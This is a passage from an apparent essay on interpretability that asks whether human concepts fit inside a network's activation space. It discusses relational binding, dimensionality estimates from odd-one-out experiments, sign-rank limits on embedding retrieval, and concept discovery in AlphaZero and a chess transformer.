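Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, apply these ideas to interpretability. They point out that adding the vectors for "duck" and "capybara" gives the same sum whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck. They consider a simpler method than the tensor product, in which a network represents the pair (x, y) as Ax + By, with a different matrix for each position. This resembles the way attention adds information from one token to another.

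Suppose A leaves a vector unchanged and B turns it by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). With the same vectors as before, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 2) + (−1, 3) = (0, 5), and "man bites dog" becomes (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). The two sentences now have different vectors, but "man bites dog" has the same vector as "dog" alone. Representing both order and fillers takes four dimensions here, so using only two produces collisions like those in the 120-degree layer. With thousands of dimensions and few active concepts, such collisions should be rare.

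If networks bind in this way, a concept could have several directions. The direction for "toxic" in the current word might be v, while the direction for "the previous word was toxic" is Av, where A is the binding matrix. A sparse autoencoder would list them as two unrelated entries, which Wattenberg and Viégas call *echo features*. A probe trained on one kind of token could find Av, while steering might work mainly through v. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture in an idealised setting. If it is right, premise 1 would need a separate direction for each concept in each role.

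Another method of binding doesn't use concept directions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that some language models seem to attach a kind of identifier to each token. Two tokens belong together if the identifier parts of their activations nearly match. The identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case no dictionary entry would correspond to them.

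More recent evidence suggests that models use several mechanisms at once, although researchers had mostly believed that they rely on position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Carl loves soup" and is asked what Bob loves. A *positional* mechanism would look for the food in the second pair, a *lexical* mechanism would find it through the word it is bound to, "Bob", and a *reflexive* mechanism would use a pointer to "jam" itself. The paper found that position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the other two mechanisms give sharper signals.

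These results are evidence against describing an activation purely as a sum of human concepts, each scaled by its strength. "Second in the list" and "the thing that goes with Bob" are facts about one particular text, and the model has to represent them along with "jam" and "food". This information may also be spread over several tokens, so the activation at any single token may not determine who loves what. A network can therefore distinguish thoughts that the concept coordinate space puts at the same point.

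## How many dimensions human concepts need

Premise 3 of the counting argument compares the number of human concepts with the number of dimensions in activation space. But a set of concepts can need far fewer dimensions than it has members, as the days of the week do. We therefore need to estimate both how many concepts people have and how many independent dimensions are needed to represent them.

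### Counting concepts

People have many concepts, however we count them. The WordNet hierarchy, which *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) uses as a test case, has about 82,000 entries. The Oxford English Dictionary covers roughly half a million words and phrases, though many are obsolete. The table compares these figures with the widths of some open language models and the sizes of two sparse-autoencoder dictionaries.

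| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Dimensions in a layer of LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters (2023) | 4,096 |
| Dimensions in a layer of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 7,168 |
| Dimensions in a layer of Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 16,384 |
| Entries in the WordNet hierarchy | 82,000 |
| Entries in Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries (2026) | 131,072 |
| Words and phrases in the Oxford English Dictionary | about 500,000 |
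| Entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million |

Dictionary entries are not human concepts, and most of the 34 million never activated in Templeton and colleagues' sample. But someone who knew only 20,000 words would still have more word meanings than the widest of these layers has dimensions. People can also form new concepts from phrases, so the number of concepts has no obvious upper limit. Premise 3 is therefore true as a statement about counting.

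### The odd-one-out experiments

Psychologists estimate the number of dimensions from people's judgments of similarity. The largest project of this kind, led by Martin Hebart, uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects. Participants see three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and choose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. People might group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but not if it is wine.

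The researchers then fit a model that gives each object a list of non-negative strengths, one for each dimension, most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists, and the probability that people pair them is proportional to e raised to that similarity. Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine both at (1, 1), and table at (0, 0). Among tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the model predicts that people pair tomato with milk with probability e/(e + 1 + 1), or 58%. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2, and the probability that people pair tomato with milk falls to 21%.

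Fitting penalises the total strength of the dimensions, so those that don't help much shrink to nearly zero and drop out. In 2020, Hebart and colleagues fitted the model to 1.46 million judgments and were left with 49 dimensions. The model predicted 64.6% of choices it had not seen, while guessing would get 33.3%. People disagree too much for any model to do much better, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a ceiling of about 67.7%.

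The data later grew to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses the 66-dimensional model fitted to this larger set. The model's dimensions include perceptual properties, such as "red" and "round", and conceptual ones, such as "animal-related".

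Researchers have since given the same task to neural networks. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* fits the same kind of space to an image network's choices, treating the network as another participant. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected judgments from ChatGPT-3.5, which processes text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also processes images. They derived a 66-dimensional space for each model and another for people, and found that the models' spaces were strongly aligned with the human one.

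The layers of these two models almost certainly have thousands of dimensions, but their choices fitted into 66. The experiment measures how many dimensions noticeably affect one kind of choice, and the system making the choice can have many more. The estimate of 66 for humans therefore isn't an upper limit on the number of dimensions human concepts have.

### What the estimate depends on

A table of inner products between 1,854 objects has rank at most 1,854, so this experiment could not reveal more dimensions than that. THINGS also contains only objects that people can photograph, so it leaves out concepts such as "irony", "justice" and "because". A narrower set of pictures can reveal distinctions that a broad one barely captures. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied a similar method to 600 photographs of materials and obtained 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments.

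The number of dimensions found for the same 1,854 objects rose from 49 with 1.46 million judgments to 66 with 4.7 million. There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger set covers less than half a percent of them. If only two objects share a property, a random triplet includes both about once in 573,000 draws, so the smaller set would test the pair two or three times and the larger one about eight times. Most human concepts are rare, so their dimensions are easily lost in this way.

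*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an experiment in which different groups of people were asked to judge the same 190 objects by their appearance, their function or the places where they usually occur. The researchers chose these instructions to bring out different dimensions, each of which may carry little weight when people judge general similarity, as in the THINGS experiments.

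The formula that turns people's choices into distances can affect how many dimensions the fitted space needs. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) point out in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that a change to the distances can alter the dimensionality even when it keeps their order. For example, four objects at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line are 1, 2 or 3 apart. Taking square roots turns these distances into 1, 1.41 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, but fitting them exactly now takes three dimensions, with the objects at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). After the same change, 1,854 evenly spaced objects on a line would need 1,853 dimensions.

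If someone picks toothpaste as the odd one out from an alligator, a panda and toothpaste, we learn that the alligator is closer to the panda than to the toothpaste, but not by how much. We learn more from how often people make each choice, but we need a formula to convert these frequencies into distances, and a different formula could give a different number of dimensions.

### Evidence for more dimensions

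An older argument for more dimensions concerns nearest neighbours. According to *A Proposal for Linguistic Similarity Datasets Based on Commonality Lists* (2016), Tversky and Hutchinson showed in 1986 that, in people's similarity judgments, the word "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of each fruit's name.

Geometry limits how many words can share a nearest neighbour. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of both "apple" and "pear", then apple and pear are at least as far from each other as either is from fruit. The angle at "fruit" is therefore opposite the longest side of the triangle, so it is at least 60 degrees. *Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) credits this observation to Eppstein, Paterson and Yao. At most six such angles fit around a point, so in two dimensions "fruit" can be the nearest neighbour of at most six words. The limit is 12 in three dimensions and 24 in four.

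Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, turned this into a test of spatial models. For each item, they count how many others have it as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of 20 fruits, and "apple" is the nearest neighbour of "fruit", the average is (20² + 1²)/21, or about 19. For points on a flat map, the average can't exceed 6.

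This is evidence against the two- and three-dimensional maps that psychologists often drew, but not against maps with a few dozen dimensions. In 24 dimensions, one point can be the nearest neighbour of 196,560 others, which is more than the number of entries in WordNet.

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, Steyvers and Tenenbaum found that most words in word associations, WordNet and Roget's thesaurus have few links, while a few "hubs" have very many. High-dimensional vector models such as Latent Semantic Analysis did not show this pattern, so having enough dimensions does not by itself produce it.

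Hubs are much easier to produce if similarity is an inner product instead of a distance. If "apple" is at 1, "pear" at 1.1 and "fruit" at 5 on a line, each fruit has its largest inner product with "fruit", and the same would hold for a thousand fruits. The limit on how many concepts can share a nearest neighbour therefore applies only to theories that treat similarity as closeness.

In newer work using brain recordings, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that activity in people's visual cortex is scale-free, meaning that its variance shrinks steadily from one dimension to the next without a natural cut-off. If the variance along the nth dimension were proportional to 1/n, for example, the first 66 of 10,000 dimensions would hold just under half of the total variance. The dimensions were strongly shared across individuals, which is hard to explain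 as noise. These findings contradict theories in which high-level visual cortex uses few dimensions.

Methods that compare tables of similarities could not detect this part of the signal. Odd-one-out experiments may miss small dimensions for a similar reason, because a few large ones dominate the similarities. But the visual cortex responds to more than concepts. Two photographs of the same dog differ in pose, lighting and background, and some of the dimensions presumably represent those differences.

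Even if human concepts occupied a million-dimensional space, a much smaller space could hold a good approximation of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) uses in its proofs, bounds the error. A standard version guarantees that any 100,000 points can be mapped into about 2,700 dimensions without changing any distance between them by more than 11%. People's similarity judgments are probably not precise enough to reveal an error of that size. The guarantee covers only distances between the chosen points, so it does not extend to every combination of them.

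### Groupings that a space cannot realise

A concept also sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. A linear probe does this by comparing an inner product with a threshold. Search engines built on embedding models similarly return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied which sets of documents such a system can return in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

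A table can record which documents answer which queries, with a row for each query, a column for each document, and a plus where the document belongs to the answer and a minus where it doesn't. The *sign rank* of the table is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with those signs. Inner products between vectors in R^d form a table of rank at most d, so the sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions that gives every entry the right sign. Weller and colleagues proved that giving each query its own threshold instead of zero saves at most one dimension.

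Take three documents and three queries, each of which should return one document:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | + | − | − |
| Query 2 | − | + | − |
| Query 3 | − | − | + |

The table has rank 3 if we replace its signs with 1 and −1. But its sign rank is 2, because the three vectors of the 120-degree layer lie in a plane and their inner products, 1 and −0.5, have the right signs.

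Two dimensions are not enough for four documents if each query must return exactly one of them. Each document needs a half-plane that contains no other document, so the documents on either side of it must be more than 180 degrees apart. For four documents, these angles would have to add up to more than 720 degrees, but they add up to exactly 720 because they count each gap between neighbouring documents twice. The sign rank for four documents is therefore 3, and it remains 3 for any larger number because we can place the documents around a circle in three-dimensional space and use a tilted plane to cut off one at a time.

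Bangachev and colleagues review the general result that if every query should return at most k documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many documents there are. Five dimensions are therefore enough to return any pair from a billion documents, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The code in *How a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions* similarly kept sparse states distinct, but by tiny margins.

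If linear probes must be able to pick out every group of items, whatever its size, the number of dimensions must grow with the number of items. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents 4,097 items. The items' vectors are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with at least one positive weight, equals zero. Consider the group of items with positive weights. If a probe gave positive readings for this group and negative readings for all other items, the same weighted sum of its readings would be positive. But that sum must be zero because the probe is linear, so no probe can pick out this group. Giving each probe its own threshold raises the limit by only one item, to 4,097.

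Some structured patterns also require very many dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of patterns for which the required dimension grows exponentially with a parameter m.

### What trained vectors achieve

Weller and colleagues tested how far optimisation gets in practice. They gave every query and document its own vector and adjusted the vectors directly on the test data, which no real embedding model can do. There was one query for each pair of documents. They added documents until the training could no longer return every pair correctly, repeated this for a range of small dimensions, and fitted a cubic curve to the breaking points. Extending the curve gave these limits:

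| Dimensions | Documents before some pairs fail |
|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

These figures describe what one training method achieves with vectors of length 1, extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. They are not geometric limits, since five dimensions are enough to return any pair of documents if precision is unlimited. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different training objective succeeded in far fewer dimensions. They also proved that on the order of k log n dimensions are enough to return any k of n documents with nearly the largest margin possible in any number of dimensions. Their result makes a shortage of dimensions look less serious than the extrapolated table does.

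Real embedding models did far worse than the freely trained vectors. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from simple facts, such as which people like quokkas, with two correct documents for each question. In a version with only 46 documents, freely trained vectors needed just 12 dimensions to solve the task. The best embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the documents and questions together, so the embedding models' failures must come mostly from what they learned and from compressing each document before the question is known. A language model reads a text over many layers, so there is less need for a single probe to be able to pick out every grouping.

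### The groupings people use

Many human categories form hierarchies rather than arbitrary groupings. Gokhale and colleagues proved that any tree-shaped hierarchy, however large, fits into three dimensions.

Suppose that "animal" contains "mammal" and "bird", and "mammal" contains "dog". Walk through the tree and number each arrival and departure in order. Animal gets the interval 1–8, mammal 2–5, dog 3–4 and bird 6–7, and a concept falls under another exactly when its interval lies inside the other's. To test whether something is a kind of mammal, take its arrival number t and compute

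(5 − t)(t − 2) = 7t − t² − 10.

This is the inner product of (7, −1, −10) and (t, t², 1). It is 2 for dog and −4 for both bird and animal, so only dog passes.

WordNet is not a perfect tree because some concepts belong to several categories, but Gokhale and colleagues' method still represented its 82,000 entries in 152 dimensions without error. The Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of biological terms, has only 24,000 entries but took 492 dimensions, so the shape of a hierarchy can matter more than its size. The worst hierarchies need a number of dimensions proportional to the number of entries. These vectors encode only whether one concept falls under another. They also come from an explicit construction, which shows that such a representation exists but doesn't show that networks learn it.

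### Which version of premise 3 is true

Human concepts clearly outnumber a network's dimensions. The concept coordinate space also has more dimensions than activation space, but only because it is defined to give each concept its own axis. It would have just as many dimensions if every concept were a combination of the same fifty attributes.

There is no good evidence that the space described by people's similarity judgments has too many dimensions to fit. The measured values are far below the width of a modern layer, though they probably miss a lot, and the brain recordings don't separate concepts from other visual detail. If a linear probe had to be able to pick out every possible group of items, 4,096 dimensions would be too few for 4,098 items. But that many items have about 10^1,233 possible groups, and people have concepts for almost none of them. Step 5 of the counting argument would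 need evidence that the groups people use, taken together, have a sign rank well above the width of a network's layers. The hierarchies tested so far have sign ranks well below that width.

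## Whether people and networks have the same concepts

A layer can have enough dimensions to represent a concept that the network never learned. For example, a network trained only on chess positions might have thousands of neurons in a layer but nothing in them that corresponds to irony. Human concepts fit inside a network's activation space only if each one has a counterpart there, so we have to ask which human concepts a given network has. The answer depends on what makes a network state the counterpart of a human concept, which philosophers were debating in the 1990s.

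### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space, a view known as *state-space semantics*. One of his examples is a space of faces, where each dimension is a property such as nose width and faces that look alike are close together. He drew it with three dimensions but thought that people's real face space probably has at least twenty. On this view, two people's concepts can be similar without being identical, as long as they occupy similar places in each person's space.

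Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that closeness means nothing until we know what the dimensions are. If we replace the dimension for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, faces that are close together no longer look alike. Two minds may also have different dimensions. In one example from the paper, one person thinks of rocks in terms of hardness, colour and weight, while another also uses animacy and believes that rocks are quite animate.

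Suppose the first person's concept of a rock is at (0.9, 0.3, 0.8) and the second's is at (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7). The concepts coincide on the three shared dimensions. We can't compute a distance on all four, because the first person has no value for animacy. The concepts are 0.7 apart if we fill in 0 and identical if we fill in 0.7, and the geometry doesn't determine which number to use. Yet the three-dimensional space embeds in the four-dimensional one with every sum and distance preserved. So one person's space can embed in another's even though the two people mean different things by "rock".

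Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property such as hardness. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position represents how active the neurons are. Activation space is a neural space, and the concept coordinate space is much closer to a semantic one. A match between two neural spaces doesn't by itself guarantee that meanings match.

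### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell proposed comparing networks by the distances between their representations, which does not require matching the networks' dimensions. They trained networks to sort colour samples into five colours, using four different encodings of the samples and between one and ten neurons in the middle layer. For each network, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of the 627 samples and ranked the pairs from closest to farthest. The rankings were much the same for networks with at least three middle neurons.

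Suppose a two-neuron network puts red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 3), and a three-neuron network puts them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (7, 1, 1). The red–orange, red–blue and orange–blue distances are 1, 3 and 3.2 in the first network, and 2, 6 and 6.3 in the second. Their order is the same in both networks, and we can compare them without pairing any neuron in one network with a neuron in the other.

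Churchland took this as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who denied that this kind of comparison could match the states of networks of different sizes. They also objected that even if it could, Churchland would still need an argument that similar states have similar meanings. His defenders can point out that by 1998 he no longer tied the meaning of a point to the axes, but to its position relative to other meaningful points and its causal links to things in the environment. On that view, adding a neuron doesn't have to add a dimension of meaning.

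Matching a person's concepts to a network's depends heavily on the causal links, because distances alone can leave several matches possible. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle, we could turn the circle so that Monday landed on Tuesday, and every distance would stay the same. Counting reflections, there are 14 ways to match the circle with itself that preserve every distance, and we can't tell from the distances which one is right. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem because they knew which colour sample had produced each activation.

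Their networks had also all learned from the same samples, whereas people have different histories and pick up different beliefs. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that, partly for this reason, Churchland's supporters can't use these simulations to answer Fodor and Lepore.

Researchers now make similar comparisons between brains and networks, called *representational similarity analysis*. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that a good match can lead to wrong conclusions about how the two systems work. For instance, if every round object in a test is orange and every long object is green, a system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to colour could produce the same table of similarities. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, found only weak evidence that brains and AI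 systems naturally converge on common representations, and much disagreement about how to measure this. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* expresses doubt that a single measure would be enough.

### Shared, human-only and machine-only concepts

Chess is a good place to look for real cases, because people have written down centuries of chess concepts and machines play better than people do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which they first posted as a preprint in 2023, write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. This gives three groups:

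- **M ∩ H**, the concepts that both have.
- **H − M**, the concepts that only humans have.
- **M − H**, the concepts that only the machine has.

Their example of machine-only knowledge comes from the board game Go. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised him and the commentators with the 37th move.

All human concepts have counterparts in the machine only if H − M, the set of concepts that only humans have, is empty. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in M − H, which only the machine has, but these don't bear on the question because a machine could have every human concept and thousands more. Human-only concepts are much harder to establish, because one successful intervention can show that a network uses a concept, while a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong shape.

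There is good evidence that people and networks share many concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the network's representations and human chess concepts. So a network can arrive at human concepts because they are useful for the task, without copying them from people. This gives some support to premise 1, but only for concepts that help to win at chess.

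### The rank test

Schut and colleagues first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. At each layer, they stacked the activation vectors into a matrix and computed its rank.

| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
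| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had the higher rank by 412 dimensions (about 5%) at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, and by 227 (about 3%) at layer 23, which helps to choose the move. The raw inputs don't explain the difference, since AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank there. Schut and colleagues treated rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts, and took this as evidence that M − H isn't empty.

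Rank is a poor proxy for the number of concepts because many concepts can share a few dimensions. In Bushnaq's example, a thousand animals share fifty. Rank also counts a faint direction the same as a strong one. The activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1, but changing the last one to (3, 0.001) raises the rank to 2. The rank can't exceed the number of positions sampled. Using more positions than neurons removes that limit, but the rank could still rise if the sample grew.

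The two ranks also don't show how much the spans overlap. Because they differ by 412, AlphaZero's games must reach at least 412 dimensions that the sampled human games don't. But the ranks, 7,857 and 8,269, add up to 16,126, which is less than the 16,384 dimensions of the activation space. The two spans could therefore share only the zero vector, and the human games would then have 7,857 dimensions of their own. This is very unlikely, since both samples consist of chess positions and pass through the same network, but the ranks alone don't rule it out. Computing the rank of the two samples together would show how much the spans overlap.

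A more basic problem is that both figures describe AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues say they compared the games "through the lens of the AZ network". The human column records how the network responds to positions that grandmasters reached, not how grandmasters think about them. A grandmaster might choose a complicated line because the opponent is tired or short of time. AlphaZero was trained to play the best move, not to exploit a particular opponent, so its activations may not represent this reason. The test can't detect a human-only concept of this kind. It could also miss a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use on the board. The result is evidence that the two sets of games differ, but only indirect evidence that the two sets of concepts do.

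### From lines of play to concept vectors

To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations. They compared the line AlphaZero preferred with one it explored but rated clearly worse, and looked for a vector whose inner product with the activations was higher along the preferred line at every step. Among such vectors, they picked the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries.

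Suppose a two-neuron layer produces the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) qualifies because its dot products with the preferred activations, 3 and 4, are higher than those with the rejected ones, 1 and 2. The vector (0, 1) fails because at the second step its dot product is 2 on the preferred line and 3 on the rejected one. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the preferred line must have the lower values instead. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off later, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident.

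They searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move. These positions should involve things AlphaZero learned late. They then applied two filters.

1. *Teachability.* For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, which are other positions where the same vector separates the good line from the bad one. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. They trained this "student" on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.
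2. *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many they used. This removed a further 27.1%.

Out of 10,000 candidate vectors, about 175 would pass both filters. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

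The novelty filter has the same weakness as the rank test, since its "human" directions also come from AlphaZero's activations. The method can't test the linear representation hypothesis either, because it assumes that every concept is a vector. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that take another form.

### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles taken from the prototypes, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated.

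| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They covered 13 concepts between them, and scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with this mix of results the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its error, but the result is less certain than the published figure suggests.

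Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They did make this kind of comparison for the student networks. The grandmasters may therefore have improved partly because they learned something general, such as that AlphaZero usually picks the strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming. They call the study a proof of concept.

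In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

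Whether this is a new concept or a new use of old ones depends on what we count as new. Schut and colleagues admit that any description in words will resemble existing concepts. If this concept combines ones people already have, the human concept span might have contained it all along. If the grandmasters did learn it, it is now also a human concept, so the boundary between H and M − H moves as people learn.

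### Human concepts inside a chess transformer

A study of a different chess program is more directly relevant to H − M. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It has 270 million parameters and 18 layers of 1,024 dimensions. They trained probes for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), using positions that experts had labelled.

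The probes were typically 70–85% accurate at layers 2 and 5, but usually only 50–65% accurate at layer 15. Guessing would be 50% accurate if half the positions contained the concept. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do, and that representations become more "alien" in deeper layers, which have more influence on the move chosen.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Memorised openings are useless there, but the concepts still apply. On 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, probes trained on standard chess did worse in every case. With the sparse vectors that the researchers call concept vectors, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The researchers report a drop of 10–20%, but across all six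 concepts and three kinds of probe, the drop ranges from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

Neither result shows that the transformer lacks the concepts. The early layers are close to a plain description of the board, from which a probe could work out some concepts by itself, so high accuracy there may say little about what the transformer has learned. Running the same probes on an untrained copy would help to separate what the transformer has learned from what the probe works out. Low accuracy at layer 15 may mean that the transformer used the concept earlier and discarded it, or that it stores the concept in a form these probes can't read. A third kind of probe, a small neural network that reads all the tokens in a layer together, should be better at finding such forms but scored lowest overall, perhaps because it had too few positions to learn from.

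The layer-by-layer pattern matters for premise 1 because that premise is about a particular layer. Human concepts could have counterparts at layer 2 but not at layer 15 of the same network.

### New words for unshared concepts

If people and networks have different concepts, ordinary words may be a poor way to describe what happens inside a network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we need new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information. The paper demonstrates one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

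*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's account of the later experiments, explains how the researchers create such a word. They freeze the language model, add a new word to its vocabulary, and train only that word's vector until prompts containing the word produce the kind of answer in the training data. A single vector then represents the concept, however many English words it would take to describe.

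In one experiment, the training data for the new word consisted of very terse, one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with a few clipped words, closer in tone to the training data than its reply when they asked for a single sentence. Asking for a "lack answer" also worked to some extent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such words *machine-only synonyms*.

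Gemma and English speakers share the word "lack", but in this kind of prompt it affects Gemma in a way that no English speaker would expect. A direction that researchers label with a human word could be equally misleading. But the concept behind the new word, a terse style of answer, is easy for people to grasp from examples, so the experiment found a new name for a familiar concept more than it found an alien concept.

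The models can also describe new words at length. After training on incorrect answers, Gemma described the new word's answers as incomplete or incoherent, like "a digital shrug". The researchers test such descriptions by replacing the word with its description in the prompt and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Hewitt cautions that nobody yet knows when these descriptions are reliable, and they may fail for concepts that are less closely tied to particular words.

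Successfully training a new word shows that the frozen layers could already produce the behaviour, given the right input vector, but it doesn't prove that the model had the concept beforehand. It is a useful test for the human concepts that Hewitt and colleagues want to teach machines. If no single vector works, the model may lack the concept, or the concept may need more than one vector.

### Whether networks need human concepts at all

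Some philosophers doubt the assumption behind all this work, that a network must develop human concepts to do what humans do. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that a network trained to label pictures only has to estimate the probability of each label. Shoes and sweaters differ in shape, which people use, and in fine texture, which people mostly ignore. A network could rely on texture alone and do very well.

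He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Part of a network represents the concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Many published claims satisfy only the first of these two conditions.

Freiesleben's strongest evidence against shared concepts comes from *adversarial examples*. In a famous case, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. If the network had relied only on the features that people use, the noise wouldn't have changed the classification. He cites Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks learn patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict the label, even in new pictures. Freiesleben himself speculates that there are probably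 many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

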